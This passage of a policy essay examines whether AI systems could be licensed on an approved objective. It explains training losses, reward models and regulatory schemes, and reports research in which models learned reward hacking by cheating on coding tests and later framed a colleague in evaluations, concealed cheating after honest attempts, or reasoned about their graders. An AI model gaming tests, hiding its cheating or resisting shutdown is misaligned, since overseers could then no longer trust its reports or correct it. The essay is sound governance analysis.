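The scheme moves from audits to registration, then licensing, then prohibition. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is in tier 1 because it excels at a single task. In February 2025 the institute put OpenAI's o3 model in tier 2 because it considered the model general and intelligent but not autonomous. Agents that carry out long tasks on their own would now also count as autonomous, which would put the best of them in tier 3.

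Tier 3 requires a proof that the system is controllable and will never resist being turned off. Nobody has produced such a proof for a large language model. The institute hopes that AI systems will soon write code that performs the same tasks and comes with proofs, replacing neural networks that nobody can verify. Until then, the tier 3 licence is in practice a prohibition.

The tier 3 specifications come closer to an explicit objective than anything else in either design. They would have to be mathematically exact, like the sum of minutes in the delivery program. But they set limits on a system, such as a requirement to obey the off-switch, and leave the developer to choose its objective. For example, the delivery program could follow a rule against using a certain road while pursuing almost any objective on the other roads.

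### Registration, private regulators and opting in

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar at Johns Hopkins University, argues that governments know too little about advanced models to write good standards for them. In *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (2026), she proposes starting with a national register. Developers who wanted to deploy a frontier model in the country would tell the government, in confidence, the model's size, the computing power and data used to train it, the tests they ran, and what they knew of its capabilities and risks. They would not have to pass any test. Hadfield calls the aim "legibility", meaning that the state can see what companies are building, not that anyone can understand the inside of a model.

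A registration scheme could include one of a licence's powers by letting the government withdraw permission to use a model without first deciding whether to grant it. Commercial buyers would have to check that a model was registered, as employers must check that a worker is allowed to work in the country. If the government discovered a serious danger, it could suspend the registration, and buyers would have to stop using the model. Their computers might check the register every time they sent the model a request.

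However, the off-switch works through customers, so it would not stop a developer from using its own model. Hadfield leaves open whether a business that downloads a model and runs it internally should have to check the register. The list of disclosures does not include the objective, but the reward functions and the behaviour specification would be easy to add. Officials could then study explicit objectives in the register without having to approve them.

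Her second proposal, which she developed with Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, is to license the regulators. In Hadfield and Clark (2026), *Regulatory Markets*, governments set the outcomes they want, and private regulators compete to find ways of achieving them. Every AI company in the regulated field must hire one of these regulators, and companies would compare them on cost and efficiency. The government audits each regulator's results against the required outcomes and can suspend, restrict or revoke its licence.

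Hadfield and Clark illustrate this with seven regulators of facial recognition. Three check whether the training data represents the population, three run statistical tests on the system's results, and one asks jury-like panels to judge whether the results are fair. One country might license all seven, while another might refuse the one that uses panels. A company could choose its regulator according to the countries where it wants to sell.

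The scheme depends on the government being able to tell whether a regulator has succeeded. For self-driving cars, the government can count accidents. Judging a regulator's success would be much harder when it oversees the aims of powerful AI because, as Yudkowsky warned, a machine may behave well only until it is powerful enough not to. For the risk that models help people make biological weapons, Hadfield and Clark would begin with a group of experts who judge whether a regulator's tests justify high confidence. A similar group could judge methods of examining objectives, but it would have no accident statistics with which to correct its mistakes.

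Dean Ball's framework also uses private regulators, but developers can choose whether to join. A government commission licenses the regulators, which set technical standards for safety and security and audit developers once a year. A developer that joins and meets the standards is protected from lawsuits over harm that other people cause by misusing its models, unless the developer was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. A developer that doesn't join can keep operating, but anyone harmed by misuse of its models can still sue it.

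A private body can remove a developer's protection, and the commission can revoke the private body's licence, which removes protection from every developer that body covers. Suppose companies A and B both choose the most lenient body, and B's model causes a disaster. If the commission revokes the body's licence, A loses its protection too. Ball calls this a blunt instrument and hopes it will discourage companies from choosing a lax regulator. It might also discourage the commission from revoking a licence, since that would punish companies that had done nothing wrong.

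The incentive also has little to do with objectives. It covers misuse by others, such as a fraudster using a model to write convincing emails. If a customer uses a model properly and it causes harm by pursuing a goal nobody intended, that does not look like misuse, so the developer would probably remain liable. A private body could still make an approved objective part of its standards, but a developer that disliked the standard could decline to join.

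### Competition and expertise

The economic objection is that licensing protects large companies from small ones. Wheeler, who oversaw more than three million licences to use the radio spectrum, concludes from that experience that a licence is "an act of exclusion". Broadcasters were supposed to provide a diversity of voices in return for their licences, but over time the industry persuaded the government to weaken or drop such conditions, while keeping more of its privileges. Medicines provide another warning. A study cited by Guha and colleagues put the median cost of bringing a new drug or biological product to market at $985 million.

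Spectrum licences exclude rivals partly because two stations broadcasting on the same frequency in the same place interfere with each other. AI has no such limit, as Wheeler points out, so an authority could license every developer who qualified. Thresholds would also exempt most small companies, at least at first. Ball warns that a fixed threshold eventually captures them as today's frontier becomes ordinary. But raising the threshold would exempt small models that have caught up with the large models of a few years earlier.

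Requiring a developer only to write down a model's objective might cost little. Showing that the trained model actually has that objective would cost far more, because it takes researchers who study the insides of models. The largest companies can most easily afford them, so the objection is strongest against the version of the proposal that would provide the most safety. Evidence from other licences does not settle whether the cost is justified. Guha and colleagues report that licensing previously unregulated health-care occupations improved the quality of service, while some studies of other occupations found diminishing returns as requirements became stricter.

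Agencies may also lack the staff to judge applications. Guha and colleagues doubt that the government can hire and keep enough technical experts, and fear that a single AI agency would duplicate the work of agencies that already know their industries. Ball adds that political support may not bring funding. Both parties in Congress have often supported export controls on advanced chips, yet the bureau that enforces them has too little funding and old computer systems.

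Ball acknowledges that the British and American AI safety institutes managed to hire able people, which partly answers his objection about recruitment. ControlAI's plan to build its regulators out of such institutes looks sensible for that reason. Hadfield's register would also give officials information that only the companies now have. These measures could narrow the knowledge gap between the agency and the developer, but they would not help where the developer does not understand the model either, as with Hibbard's inspectors.

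### The US Constitution and the speed of procedure

In the United States, a developer could challenge a licensing law as a restriction on free speech. Mark and Scher expect the First Amendment to protect the algorithms behind a model but probably not its weights. They draw on the case of Daniel Bernstein, which set no binding precedent. Bernstein needed a government licence to export an encryption program he had written, and he argued that this requirement stopped him from teaching and publishing his work. In 1996 a federal district court agreed that his software was a form of speech. As Mark and Scher read the case, the appeals court did not extend this to object code, which instructs a machine and does not communicate with people. Weights resemble object code in this respect.

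Even if courts treated models as speech, Mark and Scher think a licensing scheme could survive with proper procedural safeguards. They expect more trouble for a law that lets the government classify AI research as secret. Courts presume that such a ban on publication is unconstitutional unless the government shows a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety. They suggest the Atomic Energy Act, which restricts nuclear research in this way, as a precedent. Congress would have to pass a new law for either policy, because courts no longer let agencies claim such large powers from old, general statutes.

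A licence conditional on an approved objective might be harder to defend in court than one conditional on security or test results. A behaviour specification is prose about values, including which opinions a model should express and when it should refuse to help. An official who rejects it because of those values looks rather like a censor. The authority could defend its review more easily if it considered only aims connected with physical danger. A requirement such as Hibbard's human-happiness rule would be much harder to defend. These are guesses about how courts would rule, since none has considered such a licence.

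Mark and Scher regard slow administrative procedure as the largest obstacle to licensing AI models. The FDA's median review time for medicines was 2.8 years between 1986 and 1992. By 2018 the median for standard applications was 10.1 months, though researchers found that the agency may have saved time by relying on weaker evidence. Even ten months is a long time for a model updated almost weekly, and someone must decide which updates are big enough to need a new licence.

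One reply is that delay has different effects under a licence. When an agency is slow to write an ordinary rule, companies carry on and the public bears the risk, whereas a developer has to wait for a slow licence. This makes a slow licence safer than a slow rule, but it gives developers a strong reason to press for hasty approvals. The FDA is trying a more practical solution for medical devices that use AI. A manufacturer can submit a plan in advance describing the changes it expects to make, and the original approval covers updates that stay within that plan.

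Licensing the objective might reduce the number of renewals further. The delivery company could correct its list of driving times every morning without changing its objective, the sum of minutes, so an authority that had approved the sum would have nothing new to review. But new training data can change what a trained network pursues even if the loss function stays the same, so an authority would have to examine such a network again after substantial training.

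### Whether the licence reaches the harm

Guha and colleagues argue more generally that AI regulation is itself badly aligned. A rule may fail to reduce the harm it targets, which they call regulatory mismatch, or it may work against another goal that people value. Their example of mismatch is biological weapons. In 2023 an exercise at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology suggested that chatbots could help students without scientific training plan a pandemic. Guha and colleagues found substantially similar pointers on Wikipedia and suggested that controlling laboratories and the supply of materials might do more good than controlling language models.

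Models have become far more capable since that comparison, and in 2026 Hadfield still listed their effect on the risk of biological weapons among the unanswered questions. But the point about mismatch holds for objectives in particular. A model trained faithfully to help its users may also help a user who wants to poison someone. An authority could approve an objective that includes refusing such requests, but it would still need to test whether the refusals work and to control the poison. When harm comes from a system's own learned goal, there may be no laboratory or supplier to regulate instead, so a licence aimed at the system fits the danger better.

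Conflicts between goals are harder to avoid. Publishing a model lets outsiders find its flaws but also lets criminals remove its safeguards. Protecting people's privacy can mean collecting less information about them, which can make discrimination harder to detect. Guha and colleagues argue that such conflicts become more visible as a regulation becomes more concrete. Few regulations would be as concrete as an approved objective. When the authority adds a ten-minute penalty for driving past the school, it decides how much delay to accept for the sake of children's safety on that road.

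Opponents can fairly say that officials will struggle to agree on such numbers, but the company's program already contains one, even if it is zero minutes because nobody thought about the school. Hadfield and Clark object that private companies and standards bodies now make many such choices without answering to the public. To read the fourteen AI standards that the International Organization for Standardization had produced by summer 2022, they had to pay about $2,500 and agree not to share the copies.

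## Which objective an inspector would read

Licensing a system based on its objective makes sense only if the objective is the main thing that determines what the system does. This is clearly true of the delivery program. When an inspector asks for the objective, the firm points to the line of code that adds up the minutes. Suppose the inspector, who has legal power to see everything, then asks a company that makes a language model the same question.

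*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes in unusual detail how DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, trained one such model. Newer models are much more capable, but the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) lists the same ingredients in modern training: human feedback, feedback from other AI models, and tasks that a program can check. Each ingredient has its own objective.

### The prediction loss

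A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In the notation of *OpenRLHF* (2024), a paper on training software, pretraining reduces this loss:

loss(φ) = −Σ log p_φ(x_i | x_<i)

x_i is the token at position i, x_<i means the tokens before it, and φ stands for the model's parameters. p_φ(x_i | x_<i) is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The logarithm of that probability is 0 if the probability was 1, and falls further below 0 as the probability gets smaller. Σ means adding up the logarithms over the whole text, and the minus sign makes the total positive. If the model gives the next three words of a sentence probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, the loss is 0.7 + 1.6 + 2.3 = 4.6. If training raises the last probability to 0.4, the loss drops to 3.2.

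The inspector could understand this line in a few minutes, but it would be the same for a model trained on cookbooks as for one trained on terrorist manuals. The difference is in the training text, which for a large model runs to trillions of tokens, far more than anyone can read.

When developers fine-tune a model on examples of good answers, they keep the formula and put the user's instructions in front of the text. DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples, roughly three-quarters of them solutions to reasoning problems. It kept only correct solutions and threw out those whose reasoning mixed languages or ran to long paragraphs.

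DeepSeek's R1-Zero, an earlier version of R1 trained by reinforcement learning alone, tended to write "we" or avoid pronouns while solving a problem. DeepSeek then prepared training examples that reasoned using "I", because users found them more engaging, and acknowledged that this style may lead users to trust the model more than they should. A regulator might well care about that decision but would not find it in the loss function, which is the same whichever pronoun the examples use.

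### The reward model

To make InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors and had them rank between four and nine answers to the same prompt. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) explains how OpenAI turned the rankings into a reward. For two answers A and B to a prompt x, the reward model estimates

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_θ(x, A) − r_θ(x, B))

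where r_θ(x, A) is the score that the reward model gives answer A, and θ stands for the reward model's own parameters. The sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z), turns any number into a probability. A difference of 0 gives 0.5, and a large positive difference gives a probability close to 1. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the reward model estimates a 73 per cent chance that a person would prefer A.

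Training adjusts θ to reduce −log σ(r_θ(x, y_w) − r_θ(x, y_l)), averaged over all pairs, where y_w is the answer the contractor preferred and y_l is the other answer. This raises the preferred answers' scores relative to the others. A ranking of nine answers gives 36 pairs.

The loss depends only on differences between scores, so adding 100 to every score would leave it unchanged. A pass mark such as "no answer below 5" would therefore mean nothing until someone chose a zero point. OpenAI set one by shifting the scores so that answers written by its contractors averaged 0.

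This formula is also short, and it would be the same if the contractors had preferred rude answers. Their preferences are in θ, which for InstructGPT consisted of 6 billion numbers. The experiments in *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) included a reward model with 70 billion, and DeepSeek built its own reward model on the same architecture as DeepSeek-R1. Developers usually start from a language model and replace the last layer, which produces the next token, with one that produces a single score, as *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023) describes. So an inspector who asks for the standard the company uses to judge its language model will receive another language model with a different last layer.

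The material behind the reward model is more useful to an inspector. OpenAI, for example, put helpfulness to the user first in training, even where a request might be harmful, but told the people who evaluated the finished model to put truthfulness and harmlessness first. An official could ask why the company trained for one priority and tested for another. But the written instructions don't fully determine the rankings used to train the reward model. Contractors given the same instructions agreed with one another about 73 per cent of the time.

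DeepSeek replaced most of this human judgement with a model. For helpfulness, it had its earlier model DeepSeek-V3 compare pairs of answers four times each, in random order, and kept 66,000 pairs where the verdict was clear. For safety, it collected 106,000 prompts with answers labelled safe or unsafe under written guidelines. It then assigned each general question to either the helpfulness set or the safety set, and scored the answer only by the standard for that set. An inspector could read this rule and object that if a question about mixing garden chemicals were assigned to the helpfulness set, the answer would earn no reward for caution except by accident.

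Even a reward function that an inspector can read might mislead. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy point out that reward functions mix what people want with what they believe will bring it about. Suppose raters want true answers and believe that answers with footnotes are more likely to be true. Their rankings will teach the reward model to favour footnotes, even on false answers, and the score won't show that the raters valued footnotes only as a means to truth.

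### Reward with a penalty for change

The reinforcement learning stage brings the reward model and the language model together. Leaving out an optional term, InstructGPT's training maximises

E[ r_θ(x, y) − β log( π(y | x) / π_start(y | x) ) ]

where y is the answer that the model gives to prompt x, and E means the average over many prompts and answers. The probability of that answer is π(y | x) for the model in training and π_start(y | x) for the model as it was when the stage began. Their ratio exceeds 1 when training has made the answer more likely. The average of its logarithm, called the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the model has moved, and the number β sets the price of moving. (The optional term rewards the model for still predicting ordinary text well.)

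Suppose a flattering answer scores 1 point more than a plain one, and training has made it 20 times as likely as it was. The penalty is β times the natural logarithm of 20, or about 3β. With β at 0.05, the usual value in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, the penalty is 0.15 points, less than the 1 point gained by flattery. DeepSeek set β at 0.001, which makes the penalty 0.003 points. A β of 0.5 would make it 1.5 points, more than the gain.

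The penalty keeps the model's answers similar to those on which the developer trained the reward model, where the reward model's scores are more dependable. An inspector could therefore learn something useful from β, but only by also asking what the starting model is, because the formula looks the same whether that model is fixed or replaced during training. DeepSeek replaced it with the current model every 400 steps. R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps, so the point of comparison moved about 25 times, and the model could change a lot overall while staying close to each successive point of comparison.

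### Tasks that a program can mark

For mathematics, code and logic, DeepSeek used written rules instead of a reward model. It had found that neural reward models are prone to reward hacking during large-scale reinforcement learning, where the model being trained scores well in ways the developers did not intend. Under the rules, a correct final answer to a mathematics problem earns 1 and any other answer earns 0, and the model earns a further reward for putting its reasoning in the required format. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes rule-based marking as resistant to manipulation.

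The tasks included 26,000 mathematics problems, 17,000 programming contest questions, 8,000 bugs to fix, 22,000 multiple-choice science questions and 15,000 logic puzzles. DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs because it is hard to determine whether one is correct. In the last stage of training it added the rules, the scores from the reward models and a language reward:

Reward = Reward_reasoning + Reward_general + Reward_language

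The language reward is the share of words in the intended language. DeepSeek added it because the model tended to mix Chinese and English while reasoning. It made the model slightly less capable but its reasoning easier to read. DeepSeek used scores from the reward models only in the final 400 of 1,700 training steps, because it found that using them for longer might lead to reward hacking.

An inspector could pick a hundred of these tasks and check the marking by hand. That would show which answers earn a point, but not how the model will respond to a user who asks for help with a poison. The rules also do not describe how the model solves problems. During training, R1-Zero's score on a mathematics competition rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent, and it began to check its work, try other approaches and write "wait" far more often. No rule required these habits. They were useful, but the rules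 would have been the same if the model had picked up harmful ones.

The marking scheme may also matter less than it appears to. *Sailing by the Stars* (2025), a survey of reward models, mentions experiments in which random and incorrect rewards worked as well as correct ones for some models, including Qwen2.5-Math. An inspector would learn little from even an accurate marking scheme about how such a model came to behave as it does.

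| Objective | What the inspector receives | Can a person read it? | What it says about conduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction loss | One line, and trillions of tokens of text | The line, but not all the text | Almost nothing |
| Reward model | Billions of parameters, and the comparisons behind them | Only samples of the comparisons | A great deal, but in a form nobody can read |
| Reinforcement learning objective | One line, with a value for β | Yes | How strongly training resists change |
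| Checked tasks | Tens of thousands of marking rules | Yes, one at a time | Which answers earn points |

### What remains after training

The delivery program adds up the minutes every time it plans a round, but a language model does not calculate its training objectives when it answers. DeepSeek could have deleted its reward models and all its marking rules on the day training ended, and DeepSeek-R1 would have given the same answers.

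Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) built a theory on this separation in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They call the score used in training the base objective. A trained network might search through possible plans and pick those that do well by some standard of its own. They call such a network a mesa-optimiser and its standard the mesa-objective. Programmers write the base objective, but training produces the mesa-objective, which can be anything that led to good scores.

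Their example works like the coin game. An agent earns a reward for reaching a door in a maze. Every door in training is red, so the agent may learn to look for red things and later pass by a blue door.

A trained system may also have no inner objective. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle because a person designed it to, not because it searches for ways to do so, and Hubinger and colleagues think that most image classifiers don't search either. They add that whether a system searches depends on its internal structure and may not be clear from its behaviour. When they wrote, the conditions that produce mesa-optimisers were very poorly understood, and their argument was about what could happen rather than what had happened.

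In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), AI safety researcher Alex Turner argues that reward strengthens whatever computations led to it. He objects to the common assumption that a system trained on a reward will want that reward. DeepSeek's training method illustrates this. The model writes 16 answers to a question, and the training program subtracts the average reward from each answer's reward and divides by the spread of the rewards. If four answers earn 1 point and twelve earn 0, each correct answer gets about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. The program uses these numbers, which the model never sees, to make the correct answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all 16 answers earn the same reward, the model learns nothing from their rewards.

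In Turner's example, a person presses a button to reward a robot for putting rubbish in a bin. The robot's computations at that moment concern rubbish and bins, so the reward strengthens those computations. The robot may later learn that the button exists, but it has no history of acting to get the button pressed.

Turner limits the claim to methods, such as DeepSeek's, that adjust a system's tendencies directly without having it predict the results of its actions. He also wrote that he had not yet analysed systems that begin as pretrained language models, which have been trained on text about rewards before they receive any. *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a question posted to an online forum, cites a reply by the writer Gwern that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. *Two notions of a goal* adds that training and acting are separate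 only when training stops. If an agent goes on learning while it works, its reward function would still influence it, so an inspector would have more reason to read that function.

The dispute makes only a limited difference to a licensing authority. If Turner is right, an inspector who has read the reward function has not yet learned what the system seeks. If he is wrong and the system seeks reward for its own sake, it seeks high marks from the grader rather than what the grader was supposed to measure.

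### Same reward, different goals

In the coin game, the agent earned 10 points for the coin and nothing for anything else. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* reports that, with the same reward, putting the coin in a random place in only 2 per cent of the training levels made the agent much better at going for the coin wherever it was. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a repeat of the experiment in which agents could find a coin anywhere after training with coins scattered over only the last fifth of each level.

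Suppose the makers of two such agents apply for licences. The first agent was trained on the original levels and the second on the varied ones. Both applications accurately give the objective as "10 points for the coin", but the first agent runs to the right and the second goes for the coin. The authority could tell them apart on paper only by comparing the training levels.

Two other agents showed the same problem as the coin agent. One earned points only for opening chests, each of which needed a key. It trained in mazes with twice as many chests as keys, where it made sense to pick up every key. In mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it usually collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, though the extra keys earned nothing. The other agent learned to reach a yellow diagonal line. When offered a yellow gem and a red line, it chose the gem 89 per cent of the time, so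 it had learned to follow colour rather than shape. Nobody could have predicted this from the reward, which didn't specify what the agent should do when it had to choose between the two.

Those agents were trained in only one stage, whereas language models are trained in more than one. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents in two stages to reach objects of various shapes and colours in mazes. Most of the agents had a different target in each stage. Brown and Young then had every agent choose between the objects in 276 different pairs.

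The agents' choices were fairly consistent. Brown and Young used some of each agent's choices to score the objects for that agent, and the scores correctly predicted which object it preferred in about 90 per cent of the remaining pairs. After the second stage, the agents still preferred features of their first target, even when the second target lacked them. If the two targets shared a feature, reversing the order of the stages could change the final preferences considerably.

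These are toy agents, and a language model may not behave like them. If it does, the inspector needs to know every objective and the order in which they were used, including those from stages that the developer regards as finished. Brown and Young could predict an agent's preferences quite accurately from its training history, using a simple model with a few parameters. Nobody has done this for a large language model, but doing so would make a written training history far more useful to an authority.

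### Experiments on large models

The UK AI Security Institute has published experiments with larger systems. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) tried to reproduce work Anthropic published in 2025. They write that Anthropic found that models that learned reward hacking on coding tasks in the company's own training environments later misbehaved in unrelated tests. Golechha and colleagues could not tell whether this happened only with Anthropic's methods, which are not public.

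The institute's team used open models from two families, Olmo 3 and GPT-OSS. They gave each model programming problems and rewarded it mainly for passing the tests, but deliberately left ways to pass without solving the problem. In one version, they described these tricks in the prompt and told the model not to use them. In another, they first trained the model on about 70,000 invented news articles, blog posts and other documents that described the tricks, then left the tricks out of the prompt.

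With the tricks in the prompt, all the models learned to cheat under most settings, despite the instruction. With the documents, both Olmo models learned to cheat and both GPT-OSS models failed to, though the reward was the same. The wider misbehaviour was less consistent. One small Olmo model misbehaved in 65 per cent of trials on a test of whether it would frame a colleague. A second copy, trained the same way but with a different random seed (the number that determines chance events in training), did so in 39 per cent. Averaged over all the tests, the two copies misbehaved in 13 and 10 per cent of trials. An authority that had approved the objective would have approved both copies, as well as the GPT-OSS models that failed to learn to cheat with the documents.

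These numbers need some care because the team built the flaws into the tasks on purpose and picked each model near the peak of its cheating. The small Olmo model also drifted slightly towards misbehaviour when they repeated the training with the tricks disabled, so the cheating may not explain all of the change. The increase over such a run was clearer for the larger Olmo model. In one combined version of the experiment, the largest GPT-OSS model became better behaved.

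The experiments also give an inspector reason to doubt that a higher β is more cautious, even though it holds the model closer to its starting point. With β at 0.02 instead of 0, the larger Olmo model more often wrote out an honest attempt at the problem and then cheated without mentioning it. A developer that raised β to satisfy a regulator might make its model's reasoning less informative.

There is also some evidence on whether large models think about reward. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) studied this at OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception. Their paper, *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, reports that OpenAI's o3 and newer models reasoned more often about how someone would grade or oversee the task as capability training went on. A comment on *A toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward* notes that for o3 the increase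 came before any safety training. A commenter on *OpenAI's myopia keeps causing alignment problems* reports a similar trend in recent Anthropic models.

A model can think about its grader without caring only about its score, just as a student who loves a subject may still ask what is on the exam. The discussion *Models may behave differently in graded episodes* quotes the metagaming study as finding no misaligned persona in the model and very little successful reward hacking. Because different motives can also produce the same answers, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues are developing a way to tell those motives apart (*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, 2026).

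Two possible ways to bring the learned goal closer to the written objective are more training and finer marking. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) tested further training in simple grid worlds designed for safety research, and concluded that reinforcement learning did not correct the agents' failures. Process reward models provide finer marking by scoring each step of a solution instead of only the final answer. According to *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), they improve supervision of steps that someone can check locally, mostly in mathematics, but nobody has shown that they detect an agent pursuing the wrong objective over a long task.

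### What an approved objective could still do

A trained model's conduct depends on its written objective, but also on the data, the order of training, the starting model and chance. Hibbard's rule depends on a stronger link between objective and conduct than this. But the objective can still be worth regulating, and a supporter of licensing can point out that DeepSeek rewarded correct answers and got a model that was much better at mathematics. Developers would not spend so much effort on reward functions if they had no effect.

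The form of the objective can matter too. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) compares two training objectives. The usual one maximises average reward across training levels. The other minimises the worst regret on any level, where regret is the gap between the best possible score and the agent's score.

Suppose one level in a thousand has the coin away from the right-hand wall. An agent that always runs right loses at most a thousandth of its average reward, and training may never remove so small a loss. But its regret on that level is the full 10 points, so training to reduce the worst regret concentrates on it. The paper proves that a misgeneralised goal can survive when training approximately maximises the average reward, but not when it approximately minimises the worst regret. In grid-world experiments, regret-based methods were more robust, though they did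 not always find the ideal solution. An inspector could see which objective a developer had used, and an authority could require the better one. That requirement would help only if the two goals called for different behaviour on some of the training levels.

Supporters also reply that some systems do run on a written objective. Hubinger and colleagues count planning algorithms among them, since a planner searches through possible plans for those that score well by an explicit rule. The planner can include neural networks. If the delivery firm's program adds up driving times estimated by a network, some estimates may be wrong, but the program still picks the round with the fewest estimated minutes. A model-based agent extends this design to other tasks by learning to predict the results of its actions and choosing the actions whose predicted results score best.

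A recommender system could work the same way. Suppose networks estimate, for each video, the chance that a user will click on it, the chance that she will still be glad of it tomorrow, and the chance that she will report it. The platform could rank videos by

score = 1 × P(click) + 5 × P(glad tomorrow) − 20 × P(report)

Before launch, an official could read these weights, ask why a click counts for anything, and order the platform to set that weight to zero. The networks would stay opaque, but the trade-off between clicks and satisfaction would be explicit. Licensing on condition of an approved objective looks workable for a product like this.

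An explicit objective works less well as the aim gets broader. A planner can count minutes because they are already numbers in the program. "Harm to the user" is not, so a developer who wants to count harm has to train a network to recognise it, and the objective then contains a reward model again. The planner's predictions may be just as hard to read. Hubinger and colleagues describe TreeQN, an agent that plans with a tree search but represents states of the world in a learned code. An inspector could see that it plans, but could not easily tell what it was planning about. A sufficiently capable predicting network might also run its own search inside the planner, with its own mesa-objective.

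### Whether the rule would ban present methods

The effect of a licensing law depends on how it defines "the system's objective". If the term means the objectives used in training, every developer can comply by handing over the formulas, reward models and marking rules. The law would ban nothing, and the authority would receive a great deal of material that does not establish how the model will behave.

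If the law requires an objective that the running system actually uses to choose its actions, and that a person can understand, then no language model trained by present methods qualifies. The law would ban all of them above its threshold. Only planners and similar designs could get a licence, so the law would be prescribing an architecture, and no one has shown that such a design can do the general work of a large language model. Many of the systems that could comply, like the delivery program, are too small to need a licence.

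Developers would have a strong reason to comply in name only. A company could attach a short planning program to its language model. The program would prompt the model for ten plans, have it rate each from 0 to 100 for benefit to the user, and carry out the one with the highest rating. "Maximise the rating" is an explicit objective that anyone can read, but all the judgement would still come from the language model. To prevent this, the law would have to specify how much of the decision must come from the readable part, and it would be hard to do that without also excluding the recommender with its three networks.

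An authority could instead regulate trained models as they are, with a two-stage licence like the one for nuclear reactors. It would first approve the whole training process, including the objectives, the data, the instructions to raters and the order of the stages, and later examine the finished model. This approach fits the experimental evidence better, because it covers the other causes of a model's behaviour and allows for copies that turn out differently. However, an official could no longer read a system's aim before anyone ran it, which was the main attraction of the original proposal.

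Someone who shares Hibbard's view that unregulated AI is almost certain to be unsafe might still prefer the stricter law. They might think it reasonable to ban systems with no legible aim, and expect the ban to push research money towards designs that have one. But supporters should defend the law as a ban, not as a disclosure rule that a cooperative company could satisfy by opening its files. They should also weigh the medical, scientific and everyday uses of language models that it would stop.

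## What present laws and bills require

Legislators have so far taken up the two parts of Hibbard's proposal separately. European law requires developers to describe what they train their models to do, but lets them release the models without prior approval. Several bills in the US Congress would let officials stop a model, but their sponsors have focused on what models can do and have not required developers to state an objective.

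Suppose a company trains a general chatbot with 2 × 10^26 operations, and in the last stage of training rewards the model partly for how long people keep talking to it. The company earns several billion dollars a year and has spent more than ten billion on AI, so it is too big for the exemptions for small developers. Under a licence conditional on the objective, an inspector would examine that reward before launch and could refuse permission until the company removed it.

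### What Europe makes developers write down

The European Union's AI Act has rules for general-purpose models. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model normally counts as general-purpose if it took more than 10^23 operations to train and can generate language, images or video. The developer must write technical documentation and, on request, give it to the AI Office, the Commission's regulator for these models.

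Annex XI of the Act requires the documentation to cover the model's objective, among other things. Developers can show that they comply by signing a voluntary Code of Practice, which comes with a *Model Documentation Form*. One field, with a recommended length of 400 words, covers the training process, including its stages, the main design choices and "what the model is designed to optimise for". Another field, of 200 words, covers how and why the developer made those choices.

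In the form's sample answer, the developer first trains the model to predict the next word, then trains it on a set of human preferences to align it with human values and make it more useful. This description would fit almost any chatbot. The company in the example would have to add that it also rewarded long conversations, but it might not have to disclose how much weight it gave that reward. The sample answer gives no weights, though the field does cover "the relevance of different parameters, as applicable", which an official could read as including the weight on each reward.

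Four hundred words would have been enough for DeepSeek to name the three rewards it added together, give the value of β and explain why it used its reward models only near the end of training. An official would learn more about the reward models themselves from the 300-word field on data, where the developer describes how it obtained and labelled its training examples.

Few people would see the answer. The AI Office can request it for itself or for a national authority, but each request must state its legal basis and purpose and cover only what is strictly necessary. The Act's trade secret protections apply to whatever the developer hands over. Businesses that build products on the model do not get this field. A firm that turned the chatbot into a homework helper would receive a list of intended uses, but nobody would have to tell it about the reward for long conversations.

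The developer does not need the AI Office's approval to launch. If training the model takes more than 10^25 operations, the Act presumes that the model poses "systemic risk", and the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold or learning that it will. The developer can argue that its model is not capable enough to pose such a risk. If the Commission disagrees, the developer can still sell the model but must assess its risks, test it, report serious incidents and protect it from theft.

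The Commission has some power to act afterwards. Since August 2026 it has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also order a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The Commission could in principle use these powers on the chatbot, but it would have to show a breach of the rules or a serious risk, not just object to the chatbot's objective.

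The rules are weakest when someone changes the objective of an existing model. According to the European Commission, a business that modifies another company's model takes on the developer's duties only if it uses more than a third of the computing power that went into the original. A retailer could use a tiny fraction of that power to retrain the chatbot to make customers spend more, and it would not have to describe the new objective on the form. The threshold spares small firms a lot of paperwork, but computing power is a poor measure of how much an objective has changed.

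### Descriptions of intended behaviour

Signatories of the Code whose models pose systemic risk must also send the AI Office a Model Report, which includes a behaviour specification. *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, by a researcher at GovAI, which studies AI governance, lists the specification's four required parts: the principles the model should follow, how it should prioritise conflicting principles and instructions, the topics on which it should refuse, and its system prompt (the developer's standing instructions, placed before every conversation).

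The list does not specify how detailed the principles must be, or which system prompt to include when a model has several. The GovAI researcher argues that the specification is meant to help the AI Office judge whether the developer has done enough about systemic risks, so it must include any detail that could significantly affect those risks. On this reading, a ban on helping with bombs should make clear whether the model may still give general information about them. If the model is meant to be honest and also to withhold dangerous information, the specification should explain what happens when those aims conflict. For the same reason, the developer should supply the system prompt for each of its own products that uses the model.

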